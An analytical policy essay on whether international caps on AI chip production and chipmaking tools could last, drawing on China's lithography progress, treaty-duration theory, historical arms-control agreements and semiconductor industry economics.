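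In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography machines. The planned output is low for mass production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts it at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machines still depend on Japanese parts, nobody has published their speed or accuracy, and the first ones are going to chipmakers for testing. According to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026), a chipmaker needs about a year to evaluate an unfamiliar lithography machine and at least another to approve it for production, so machines delivered in 2026 are unlikely to add much output before late 2028.

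EUV is much further away. In early 2025 Chinese engineers finished a prototype that produces EUV light, but by August 2026 it had not printed a wafer. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts from its light source, while ASML's production machines use about 600. In October the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a 15-watt source without switching it on, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

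Forecasters disagree by several years about when China will catch up. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the view of the bank UBS. The AI Futures Project estimated how many years ASML and the wider industry took to pass each stage and added them to China's starting point. It also quotes a prediction by Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

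| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s (range 2032–2038) | Large-scale production in the late 2030s (range 2037–2044) |
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Chinese government target | — | First chips in 2028 |

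Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but chipmakers didn't use its EUV machines for commercial production until 2019. So Patel could be right about 2030 and the AI Futures Project about the late 2030s. Similarly, UBS forecasts the production of DUV machines, while the AI Futures Project forecasts their large-scale use to make advanced chips, which comes later.

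The AI Futures Project calls its dates a starting point, because they rest on the history of a single company. China may move faster than ASML did, because it knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can take imported machines apart. Its government is also willing to spend without expecting a profit. But China's suppliers of lenses, lasers and light-sensitive chemicals are far less experienced than ASML's, and its chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy better ones. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that heavy state funding in China often ends in duplicated projects that survive for political reasons.

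According to the July report, a Chinese company is now building DUV machines for chipmakers to test, which makes the early 2030s more plausible for Chinese DUV than the AI Futures Project's forecast suggests. There is no comparable evidence for EUV, and the late 2030s still looks like a reasonable guess. A ten-year tool cap that began in 2027 would therefore expire around when China might have its own EUV machines. ASML's waiting list would then no longer slow China's expansion.

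A state with its own toolmaker could also keep expanding during a breakout, while one that relies on ASML would have to make do with the machines it has and would probably lose access to spare parts and repairs. If the imaginary state added capacity for another 1,000 wafers a month every six months after breaking out, it would have its million chips in about 19 months instead of 30.

For now, China depends on foreign suppliers for repairs as well as for new machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban both for China's leading chipmakers. This would lengthen China's breakout time in the short run, but ASML's finance chief has said that the ban would also push China to build its own machines, according to The Vanguard USA. If he is right, China would need ASML less by the time a tool cap agreed after such a ban expired.

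## Why do governments accept arms limits that expire?

Governments put end dates in most of the agreements they sign, even though companies can prepare for an end date and critics of the Iran deal treated its end dates as a reason to reject it. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that the end date is often what persuades governments to sign.

### Fixed terms as insurance

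A government signing an agreement can't foresee who will gain most from it. Prices change, rivals grow, and in complicated fields nobody knows how the rules will work until states have tried them. If the terms are permanent, a government that loses out must keep to them or break the agreement, so a cautious one may refuse to sign. A five-year term binds it to a bad deal for at most five years. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) concludes from a formal model that states use fixed terms more as uncertainty and their aversion to risk increase, and less as the drawbacks of a fixed term grow.

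Koremenos's example in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares. Many African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. She thinks this dispute would have been intractable without an end date. Because the agreement would expire, the African governments could accept small quotas for a few years and then bargain again. Later agreements in 1968, 1976 and 1983 changed the shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The cooperation lasted about 25 years through a series of shorter agreements.

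Quotas for AI chips would also divide production among countries growing at different speeds, so an end date might help negotiators in the same way. But if a chip agreement lapsed, a member might soon be able to build something the others considered a threat to their survival, whereas the coffee exporters risked only a fall in the price of coffee if they failed to renew their agreement.

Renegotiation also works best when governments can tell what effect the first agreement had. If AI progress slowed during a chip cap, they might not know whether the cap was the cause.

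Koremenos tested her theory on 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, chosen at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. More than half had an end date. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) reports that the share was over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Her coders judged that 60 percent of all the agreements faced high uncertainty about future gains, and end dates were more common among these. One team judged the uncertainty and another recorded the treaty terms, so the coders' expectations are unlikely to have produced the result.

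The data are less informative about arms limits. Koremenos (2009), in an earlier working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, found high uncertainty in 68 percent of security agreements and 80 percent of economic ones. But only 25 of the 145 agreements she counted were about security, and many of the security agreements in her full sample merely carry out a 1951 American law on military aid. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the choice of duration also depends heavily on which other agreements and institutions already exist.

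Koremenos rejects the idea that a permanent treaty is a more serious commitment than a temporary one. The United States has ratified several permanent human rights treaties that, in her view, required little change in its behaviour. It had to depart much further from its usual policies to support the coffee quotas, and it probably would not have done so without an end date.

### When expiry shifts power

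A fixed term is more dangerous if one state will be much stronger after it ends. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explain why a state that expects to lose power may fight even when both sides would prefer a settlement.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. While an arms limit lasts, the stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning, so it expects to gain 60 from a war (70 minus 10). After the limit expires, its rival will arm, and the stronger state's chance will fall to 40 percent. The rival will then expect to gain 50 from a war (60 minus 10) and will reject any settlement worth less. The stronger state can therefore get at most 50 by waiting, so it does better to attack while the limit holds.

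Both states would prefer a permanent 65–35 division to war, since the rival expects only 20 from a war today. The rival would gladly promise to keep to that division, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it had armed.

In this example the stronger state attacks because the shift in power (30) is larger than the two states' combined losses from war (20). If its chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, it could get up to 70 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. The speed of the shift also matters, because when power shifts slowly the rival can make a small concession each year, which is easier to deliver than a large one promised for later.

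A government that feared the end of a chip agreement could act early without going to war. It could cut off its rival's supply of parts, or leave the agreement first and expand its own fabs. Because breakout time would drop suddenly when a tool cap expired, the government would have a reason to act before then.

A second argument, which Fearon made in 1998 and Koremenos summarises, is that the longer states expect to deal with each other, the more they lose by cheating, but the harder they bargain over the original terms, because those terms will bind them for longer. A fixed term therefore makes an agreement easier to reach but gives its members less reason to comply.

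The two sides will also disagree about how long the agreement should last. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting terms that are hard to leave. It should therefore want a short agreement or an easy exit, while a state that expects to decline should want a long agreement with a difficult exit.

### Cheating as the end date approaches

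Game theory gives another reason to worry about end dates. Suppose two states decide every year whether to obey a limit. If both comply, each gains 3, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Neither state can be punished later for cheating in the final year, so both cheat then. Since they will cheat in the final year whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to comply in the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so a ten-year agreement should fail in its first year.

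Agreements with end dates don't usually fail that fast, partly because nobody knows which year will be the last. If members may renew the agreement, a state that cheats now could lose the benefits of the years after renewal. With these payoffs, complying can be worthwhile if the agreement has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each year and every state would respond to cheating by never complying again.

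Uncertainty about the other side also helps. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that if each player thinks the other might always return cooperation, both can gain by cooperating until near the end. And if a state would rather comply than cheat alone, the unravelling never starts. A government would have that preference if it believed superintelligence would kill its own citizens, but not if it only feared losing a race.

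The simple game also leaves out the fact that a state gains less from breaking an arms limit as expiry approaches. A state that starts building a forbidden factory one month before expiry gets only a one-month head start over a state that waits. It should therefore prefer to spend the last years on lawful preparation, such as designs, orders and empty buildings.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington in February 1922 to stop a race in battleship building. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in tons of displacement.

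| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty banned new capital ships that exceeded 35,000 tons or carried guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a capital ship until November 1931. The members also had to sink their surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets, which was much stricter than letting Iran store its centrifuges. The treaty's weak point was cruisers, which it limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead.

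Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last at least until 31 December 1936. If any member gave notice two years before then, the treaty would end on that date for everyone. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a member gave notice. Accounts of when the treaty could end are inconsistent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives a minimum of around 14 years and then says that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period.

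The Washington treaty had no sunset clause in the strict sense, because it would have continued if no government had acted. On 29 December 1934, two days before the first deadline, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. Time reported that the whole world had long expected this. Japan wanted the same limit as Britain and the United States, and in January 1936 it walked out of a conference on a replacement treaty.

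Britain began building two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. The United States started *North Carolina* that October. In November Japan started *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit, and carried 18-inch guns. Japanese designers had begun work on it while the treaty was in force. Japan had also built two submarine support ships designed for quick conversion into aircraft carriers, and it later converted both. A close parallel would be a phone-chip fab that its owner plans to switch to AI chips.

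The naval record fits the prediction about lawful preparation fairly well. Some countries built cruisers above the permitted size, but none secretly built a fleet of extra battleships in the treaty's last years. The treaty also affected fleets long after it expired, because battleships took so long to build. *King George V* entered service almost four years after the expiry date, and *Yamato* almost five.

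Fearon and Powell's argument fits what happened after Japan ended the treaty that had held it to 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage. The United States could then use its much larger industry, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one in late 1941 but would be only about 30 percent as strong by 1944, half the treaty ratio. That was one reason Japan attacked in December 1941, though the American oil embargo was more urgent.

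### New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its term was ten years from February 2011, and the parties could extend it by no more than five years, so it had to expire by February 2026.

The first Trump administration wanted an agreement that included China, and it did not extend New START. President Biden agreed to the full five-year extension soon after taking office, and it took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

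The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It accused the United States of non-compliance but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The State Department judged in early 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The war explains the decline in cooperation better than the treaty's approaching end date does, since Russia had little to gain from a few extra warheads.

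New START expired on 5 February 2026 and could not be extended again. President Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Washington was not interested because it did not want to limit its own arsenal while China's was growing. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant reports that the two countries were left without even an unwritten understanding. Any such deal would have ended in August, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that the United States still wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

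Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but agreed no limits. China, which has more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have over 5,000 each, to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. Analysts had expected little, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

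Koremenos's theory explains why New START had a fixed term better than it explains how the treaty ended. In 2010, China's arsenal was less than half its present size, and its growth is the kind of change that a fixed term protects a government against. The end date gave Washington the chance to ask for a different agreement. But China, the country Washington most wanted to add, had never been a member and had no reason to hurry, so the limits lapsed with nothing to replace them. A chip agreement could end the same way if a country outside it built up its own chip industry.

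The end of New START also resembles the end of a cap on chip output that leaves production lines idle. The United States and Russia both keep warheads in storage that they could mount on existing missiles, so they could exceed the old limit well before they could build new missiles or submarines.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the main example of a temporary arms agreement that became permanent. It forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers promise to share civilian nuclear technology and negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

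The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty with no end date. Italy and West Germany objected because nobody knew how inspections would affect their civilian nuclear industries or whether their neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons. Negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide on an extension. Koremenos cites these negotiations as evidence for her theory because the states with the most to lose from a bad permanent treaty were the ones that asked for a limited term.

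The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was less likely to lapse than its 25-year term suggests. Article X let a conference of members extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and did not list ending it as an option. A majority could decide for all members, so the extension did not need to go back to each national parliament. New START had neither protection, because its limits would expire unless both governments agreed to extend them.

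By 1995 the treaty had 178 members, and many of the original doubts had faded. Far fewer countries had built nuclear weapons than governments had feared in the 1960s. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors, already a majority, for an indefinite extension. Some non-nuclear states preferred further fixed terms to keep pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm. South Africa helped arrange a package that both groups could accept, and on 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote.

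The countries that gave up the end date received several promises:

- a complete ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996;
- prompt negotiations to end production of uranium and plutonium for weapons;
- "systematic and progressive" efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals;
- stronger review conferences every five years;
- work towards a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The nuclear powers only partly kept some of these promises. States finished a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Serious negotiations on weapons material never began, and the Middle East has no such zone. The United States and Russia made large cuts to their arsenals, although they might have done so anyway after the Cold War.

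Until the NPT was made permanent in 1995, non-nuclear states could threaten to support only a short extension. The treaty has lasted, so the bargain worked well for governments that mainly wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It worked less well for those that had given up the end date in return for promises of disarmament, because they lost their leverage on the day they received the promises.

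### How permanent treaties end

"Permanent" usually means only that a treaty has no end date. Most agreements in Koremenos's sample have a withdrawal clause. Arms treaties typically let a member leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". It only has to give notice, which is three months for the NPT and was six for the two Cold War treaties described below.

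Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a treaty can end as its own terms provide or whenever all its members agree (Article 54). If a treaty mentions neither ending nor withdrawal, its members cannot withdraw unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to (Article 56). A serious breach by one member can also release the others (Article 60).

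Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for signing, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Courts rarely accept this argument. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997, when Hungary used it to justify abandoning a dam project with Slovakia.

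*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a non-member country had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would almost certainly discuss this possibility beforehand, so a government could hardly call it unforeseen later.

In practice the withdrawal clause has mattered more than the Vienna Convention. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had no end date. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 without accusing Russia of cheating. He said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and hostile states, and noted that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, and two days later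 builders broke ground in Alaska for the first interceptor silos.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which had no end date, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, withdrew on 2 August 2019, and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. Russia said for some years that it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but abandoned that position in 2025. The INF case appears in the notes to the draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website as an example of how a treaty of unlimited duration can end when one important member leaves.

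North Korea is the only state to announce that it was leaving the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments still do not accept that it left legally. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

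| Treaty | Formal duration | Time in force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until two years after notice | 13 years |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 15 years |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Almost 30 years |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 31 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then unlimited | 56 years so far |

The treaties without an end date lasted longer, but five cases are too few to show that the missing date was the reason. Governments may choose unlimited terms when they expect a treaty to suit them for a long time. The ABM and INF treaties also had only two main members, whose rivalry was fairly stable until 1991. Both treaties ended when one member decided that new weapons or new rivals meant the limits were no longer worth keeping.

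A permanent limit on chipmaking could give other governments less warning than a sunset clause. Everyone knows a sunset date years in advance, but a state that plans to withdraw from a permanent agreement can choose its own date, prepare quietly and then give six months' notice. A fab takes about two years to build, so how soon the state could expand chipmaking would depend more on its preparation than on the notice period.

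When a cap on chipmaking tools expires, every member is free to buy machines and every supplier is free to sell them. A state that withdraws from a permanent treaty, however, usually does so alone. The remaining members would still be bound by their restrictions, and the Dutch government could refuse to let ASML sell to the country that had left.

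## Could permanent limits be negotiated while chip demand grows?

A permanent limit would require companies to give up future growth, and in late 2026 they were selling chips and machines faster than they could make them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and the company expects another increase next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives the latest figures for TSMC, SK Hynix (2026) published its own, and Tom's Hardware covers ASML. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, most of which goes on data centres.

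| Company | Latest quarter | Increase in a year | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue of $115.8 billion | 103% | About $130 billion next quarter |
| TSMC | Revenue of $46.7 billion | 41% | $52–54 billion next quarter |
| SK Hynix | Revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) | 328% | Memory shortage through 2030 |
| ASML | Revenue of €11.7 billion | 55% | Demand above supply in 2027 and 2028 |
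| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Capital spending of over $210 billion | 84% | $720–740 billion for all of 2026 |

Spending will probably rise again in 2027. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's finance chief expects cloud companies to increase their spending by more than 60 percent. The forecasts roughly agree, since a 60 percent increase from the 2026 level of $730 billion would be about $1,170 billion. If governments froze spending at the 2026 level, suppliers and builders would lose roughly $430 billion of expected orders in 2027 alone.

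That is a fair measure of how much business a cap would take from the companies that would lobby against it. It is not the net cost to the world, because investors would keep the money and could spend it on something else. It also leaves out whatever people would have gained from the extra computing power, which nobody can estimate well.

Many of these companies have already signed contracts for later years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory deals. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has supply agreements of up to five years with 14 major customers, and that these agreements cover more than half of its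 capacity for 2027 and 2028. A cap that began in 2027 would have to override these contracts or exempt them, and an exemption could allow several more years of growth.

### Who would lose from a cap?

Some chipmakers might make more money under a cap on output. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, because customers wanted more than twice as much memory as it could supply. Its revenue more than quadrupled in a year, and most of that increase must have come from higher prices, since no memory maker can expand its factories that quickly. A legal cap would preserve the shortage. OPEC's members accept output targets for the same reason, to keep prices high.

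Companies that already own AI chips could gain too, because chips would become scarcer and they could charge more to rent theirs out. Those that still need to buy chips would lose, including new AI companies, growing laboratories and countries with few data centres. Their customers would also pay more.

A tool cap would hurt ASML most. In the third quarter, EUV machines brought in €4.1 billion, about 35 percent of its revenue. A ban on new EUV machines would remove that income, and a ban on all new lithography machines would remove about 70 percent of its revenue. ASML would still earn money from repairs and upgrades, but an effective cap would have to limit some upgrades too.

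Investors are less confident than the chipmakers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value on 29 October after publishing their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over after investment, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. They are making up the difference by borrowing and selling shares.

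If each company is spending mainly because its rivals are, a cap that applied to all could save them money. No company has asked for one, and each may still hope to beat the others. The investors who financed the expansion would object because they are counting on the growth a cap would prevent.

### AI chips and other chips

A cap would cost less if it covered only AI chips. TSMC earned 68 percent of its third-quarter revenue from high-performance computing, 21 percent from smartphones and 4 percent from cars, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). High-performance computing also includes processors for ordinary computers and servers, according to Market Business News. Even so, phones and cars together brought in only about $12 billion of TSMC's $46.7 billion.

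A narrow cap would affect most of the industry's growth but only a small part of its production. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Phone and car makers might benefit from a cap, because they compete with AI companies for memory. If it held down production of high-bandwidth memory, memory makers could use more of their wafers for ordinary memory, and its price would probably fall.

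A tool cap or a construction ban could not be this narrow. The same EUV machines print processors for both phones and AI, and memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter. A permanent limit on the machines would eventually make phones, cars and computers more expensive too, so many more companies would have a reason to oppose it.

An output cap is the cheapest cap but also the weakest. A state with idle production lines under such a cap could have a million new AI chips about ten months after breaking out of the agreement, compared with 30 months under a tool cap. Governments that wanted the longer breakout time would have to impose costs on industries that have little to do with AI.

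### What would each government want?

The table lists the main interests of six governments whose cooperation a cap would need. The judgements about what might persuade them are inferred from their industries, since none has published a position on capping chip production.

| | What a lasting cap would cost | Why it might agree |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sales at Nvidia, growth in cloud computing and perhaps new fabs at home | A freeze would preserve its lead |
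| China | Its chance to catch up | American companies could not get further ahead |
| Taiwan | TSMC's expansion | Customers would find it harder to move production elsewhere |
| South Korea | Growth in memory exports | Scarcity would keep memory prices high |
| Japan | Sales of machines and materials, and its return to advanced chipmaking | Existing fabs would still need its supplies |
| Netherlands | Most of ASML's machine sales | ASML could still service and replace machines |

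The United States and Taiwan would disagree about where production should stay. Taiwan makes more than 92 percent of leading-edge processors, while the United States has about 12 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points*. Congress approved $52.7 billion for the American chip industry in 2022, partly to reduce this dependence. A permanent ban on building fabs would stop that effort while most of the important fabs are still within reach of the Chinese military. An output cap would be easier for Washington to accept, because companies could still move production to the United States.

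Taiwan has the opposite interest, since its importance to the world's chip supply gives other countries a reason to protect it. But TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Its chief executive said in October that it would build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the call. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count half-built plants as existing ones, and their decision would greatly affect the size of the cap.

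South Korea's economy is unusually exposed to changes in memory prices. The country's main share index rose 6.63 percent on the day SK Hynix published its results. Korean manufacturers might profit if a cap made memory scarce, as long as it did not give Chinese memory makers a protected share of the market.

Japan supplies many of the machines and chemicals that fabs use. It is also funding a new company, Rapidus, to make advanced processors, and a cap based on past production would allow Rapidus to make almost none.

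A general cap would cost the Netherlands more than the export controls it already applies. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, and a tool cap would limit those as well. Steinfeld notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments took some months to follow the American controls of October 2022. He thinks it unrealistic to expect them to keep matching every new American restriction.

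### Frozen shares or catching up?

The hardest bargain would be between the United States and China. In 2025, companies sold AI chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s. Huawei, China's largest maker, sold the equivalent of about 44,000 a month, or roughly 4 percent of that total. An agreement that fixed every country's share at the 2025 level would permanently limit China to a small fraction of world production and leave American companies in control of most AI chips. Japan gave up the Washington Naval Treaty because it was no longer willing to accept 60 percent of the American limit, so China would be unlikely to accept a much smaller share.

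China has also spent heavily to avoid this position. Steinfeld counts three national chip funds of about $20 billion, $27 billion and $40 billion, in addition to money from provinces and cities. A permanent freeze would require the government to abandon a policy of self-reliance that Xi Jinping has defended since at least 2018.

If the agreement let China's share rise to a third, China could make about 360,000 H100-equivalents a month. Assuming a five-month delay, and not counting the chips it already has, its breakout time for one million would fall from about 28 months to eight. The United States would have agreed to a treaty that shortened its main rival's breakout time. China would also keep the fabs if it later withdrew, which is the danger Scher and colleagues wanted their equipment controls to prevent.

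Letting China catch up would reverse American policy as well as weaken the agreement. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. American export controls then grew to cover high-bandwidth memory, design software and more machines, as Steinfeld describes. Both parties in Washington would find it hard to explain a treaty that let China catch up.

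China might lose less from a freeze than it appears if it could not have expanded much anyway. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has a commercial interest in playing down his competitors, but the EUV forecasts partly support him. If Chinese officials privately agree with him, they might give up ten years of expansion in exchange for something useful now. They would find it much harder to give up expansion forever, because even pessimistic forecasters expect China to have its own EUV machines eventually.

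Nvidia could make such an exchange easier. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, so continued restrictions on sales there would not lower that forecast. If the United States instead offered China a fixed number of monitored chips each year, Nvidia would gain a market and China would gain computing power without building new fabs. But China would then depend on American suppliers, which its chip funds are meant to prevent.

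### The CHIPS Act's ten-year limit

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 already sets a temporary limit on chip factories. A company that accepts a manufacturing subsidy under the act may not materially expand its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after the award.

The Commerce Department set the thresholds in September 2023. A company may not use new cleanrooms or production lines to raise the capacity of an advanced plant by more than 5 percent, measured in wafer starts. The limit is 10 percent for plants that make older kinds of chip. A company may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products used in the host country. If a company breaks these rules, the department can demand the whole subsidy back.

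The 5 percent limit covers only growth from added space or production lines. A company may still raise output by fitting more productive machines into its existing rooms, if export controls allow it to import them. This makes the rule closer to a construction ban, which has the same loophole, than to a cap on output.

Samsung and SK Hynix had the most to lose, because both make a large share of their memory chips in China. South Korea's government asked Washington in 2023 to raise the 5 percent threshold to 10 percent. The Commerce Department refused, but it dropped a proposed $100,000 ceiling on investments and agreed to measure capacity over a year instead of a month.

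American companies objected more broadly that restrictions on business with China could eventually weaken their technology by reducing the sales that fund their research. They spend nearly 19 percent of their revenue on it, according to figures Steinfeld cites. He compares the danger to the decline of Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, which cut research after the technology bubble burst and then fell behind foreign competitors. The comparison looks weaker now than when he made it in 2025, because Nvidia has since doubled its revenue without counting on sales of AI processors to China.

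Steinfeld writes that the Act was still in force in May 2025, despite the Trump administration's hostility to it. The largest recipients signed their final awards in late 2024, so their limits should last until late 2034. Nobody yet knows what they will do when the limits expire. Expiry may change little for advanced plants, because separate American controls on chipmaking equipment have no end date. In 2025 the US government withdrew the standing permission that had let Samsung and SK Hynix import American tools for their Chinese plants, and replaced it with one-year licences for 2026.

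The CHIPS Act shows that companies will accept a temporary limit on capacity if a government pays them. TSMC received a $6.6 billion subsidy and could still expand almost anywhere outside China. A worldwide cap would stop it from expanding anywhere, so its consent would cost far more. The Act's whole $52.7 billion fund is only about an eighth of the extra spending expected from cloud companies in 2027. A treaty would also need China's agreement, which the Act did not.

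### The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement

In the 1980s, Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips, and American manufacturers accused them of selling below cost. Under an agreement signed in September 1986, Japan promised to monitor export prices and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. A confidential letter mentioned a target for the foreign share of the Japanese market of slightly over 20 percent within five years, up from about 10 percent.

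The agreement had a five-year term. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods because he thought Japan was not keeping its promises. The two governments signed a new five-year agreement in 1991, which stated the 20 percent target openly and relaxed price monitoring. Foreign companies passed the target in late 1992. The second agreement ended in July 1996, and the governments replaced it with looser consultations led mainly by the chip industry.

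This record shows that two governments can renew a chip agreement and then let it end without a crisis. It is poor evidence about breakout time, because the agreement governed prices and market access and never capped the capacity of Japanese fabs. Companies could keep adding capacity while it was in force, so they had no banned expansion to start when it ended in 1996. Japan was also an American ally, and neither government feared that the other would use the extra chips to build a dangerous weapon.

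The closest thing to a cap came in 1987, when Japan's trade ministry pressed companies to make fewer memory chips so that prices would rise. They did, and American computer makers had to pay more. South Korean companies, which were not part of the agreement, earned more from their own chips and invested in new factories. The European Community complained, and in 1988 an international trade panel ruled against Japan's controls on chip prices in other countries.

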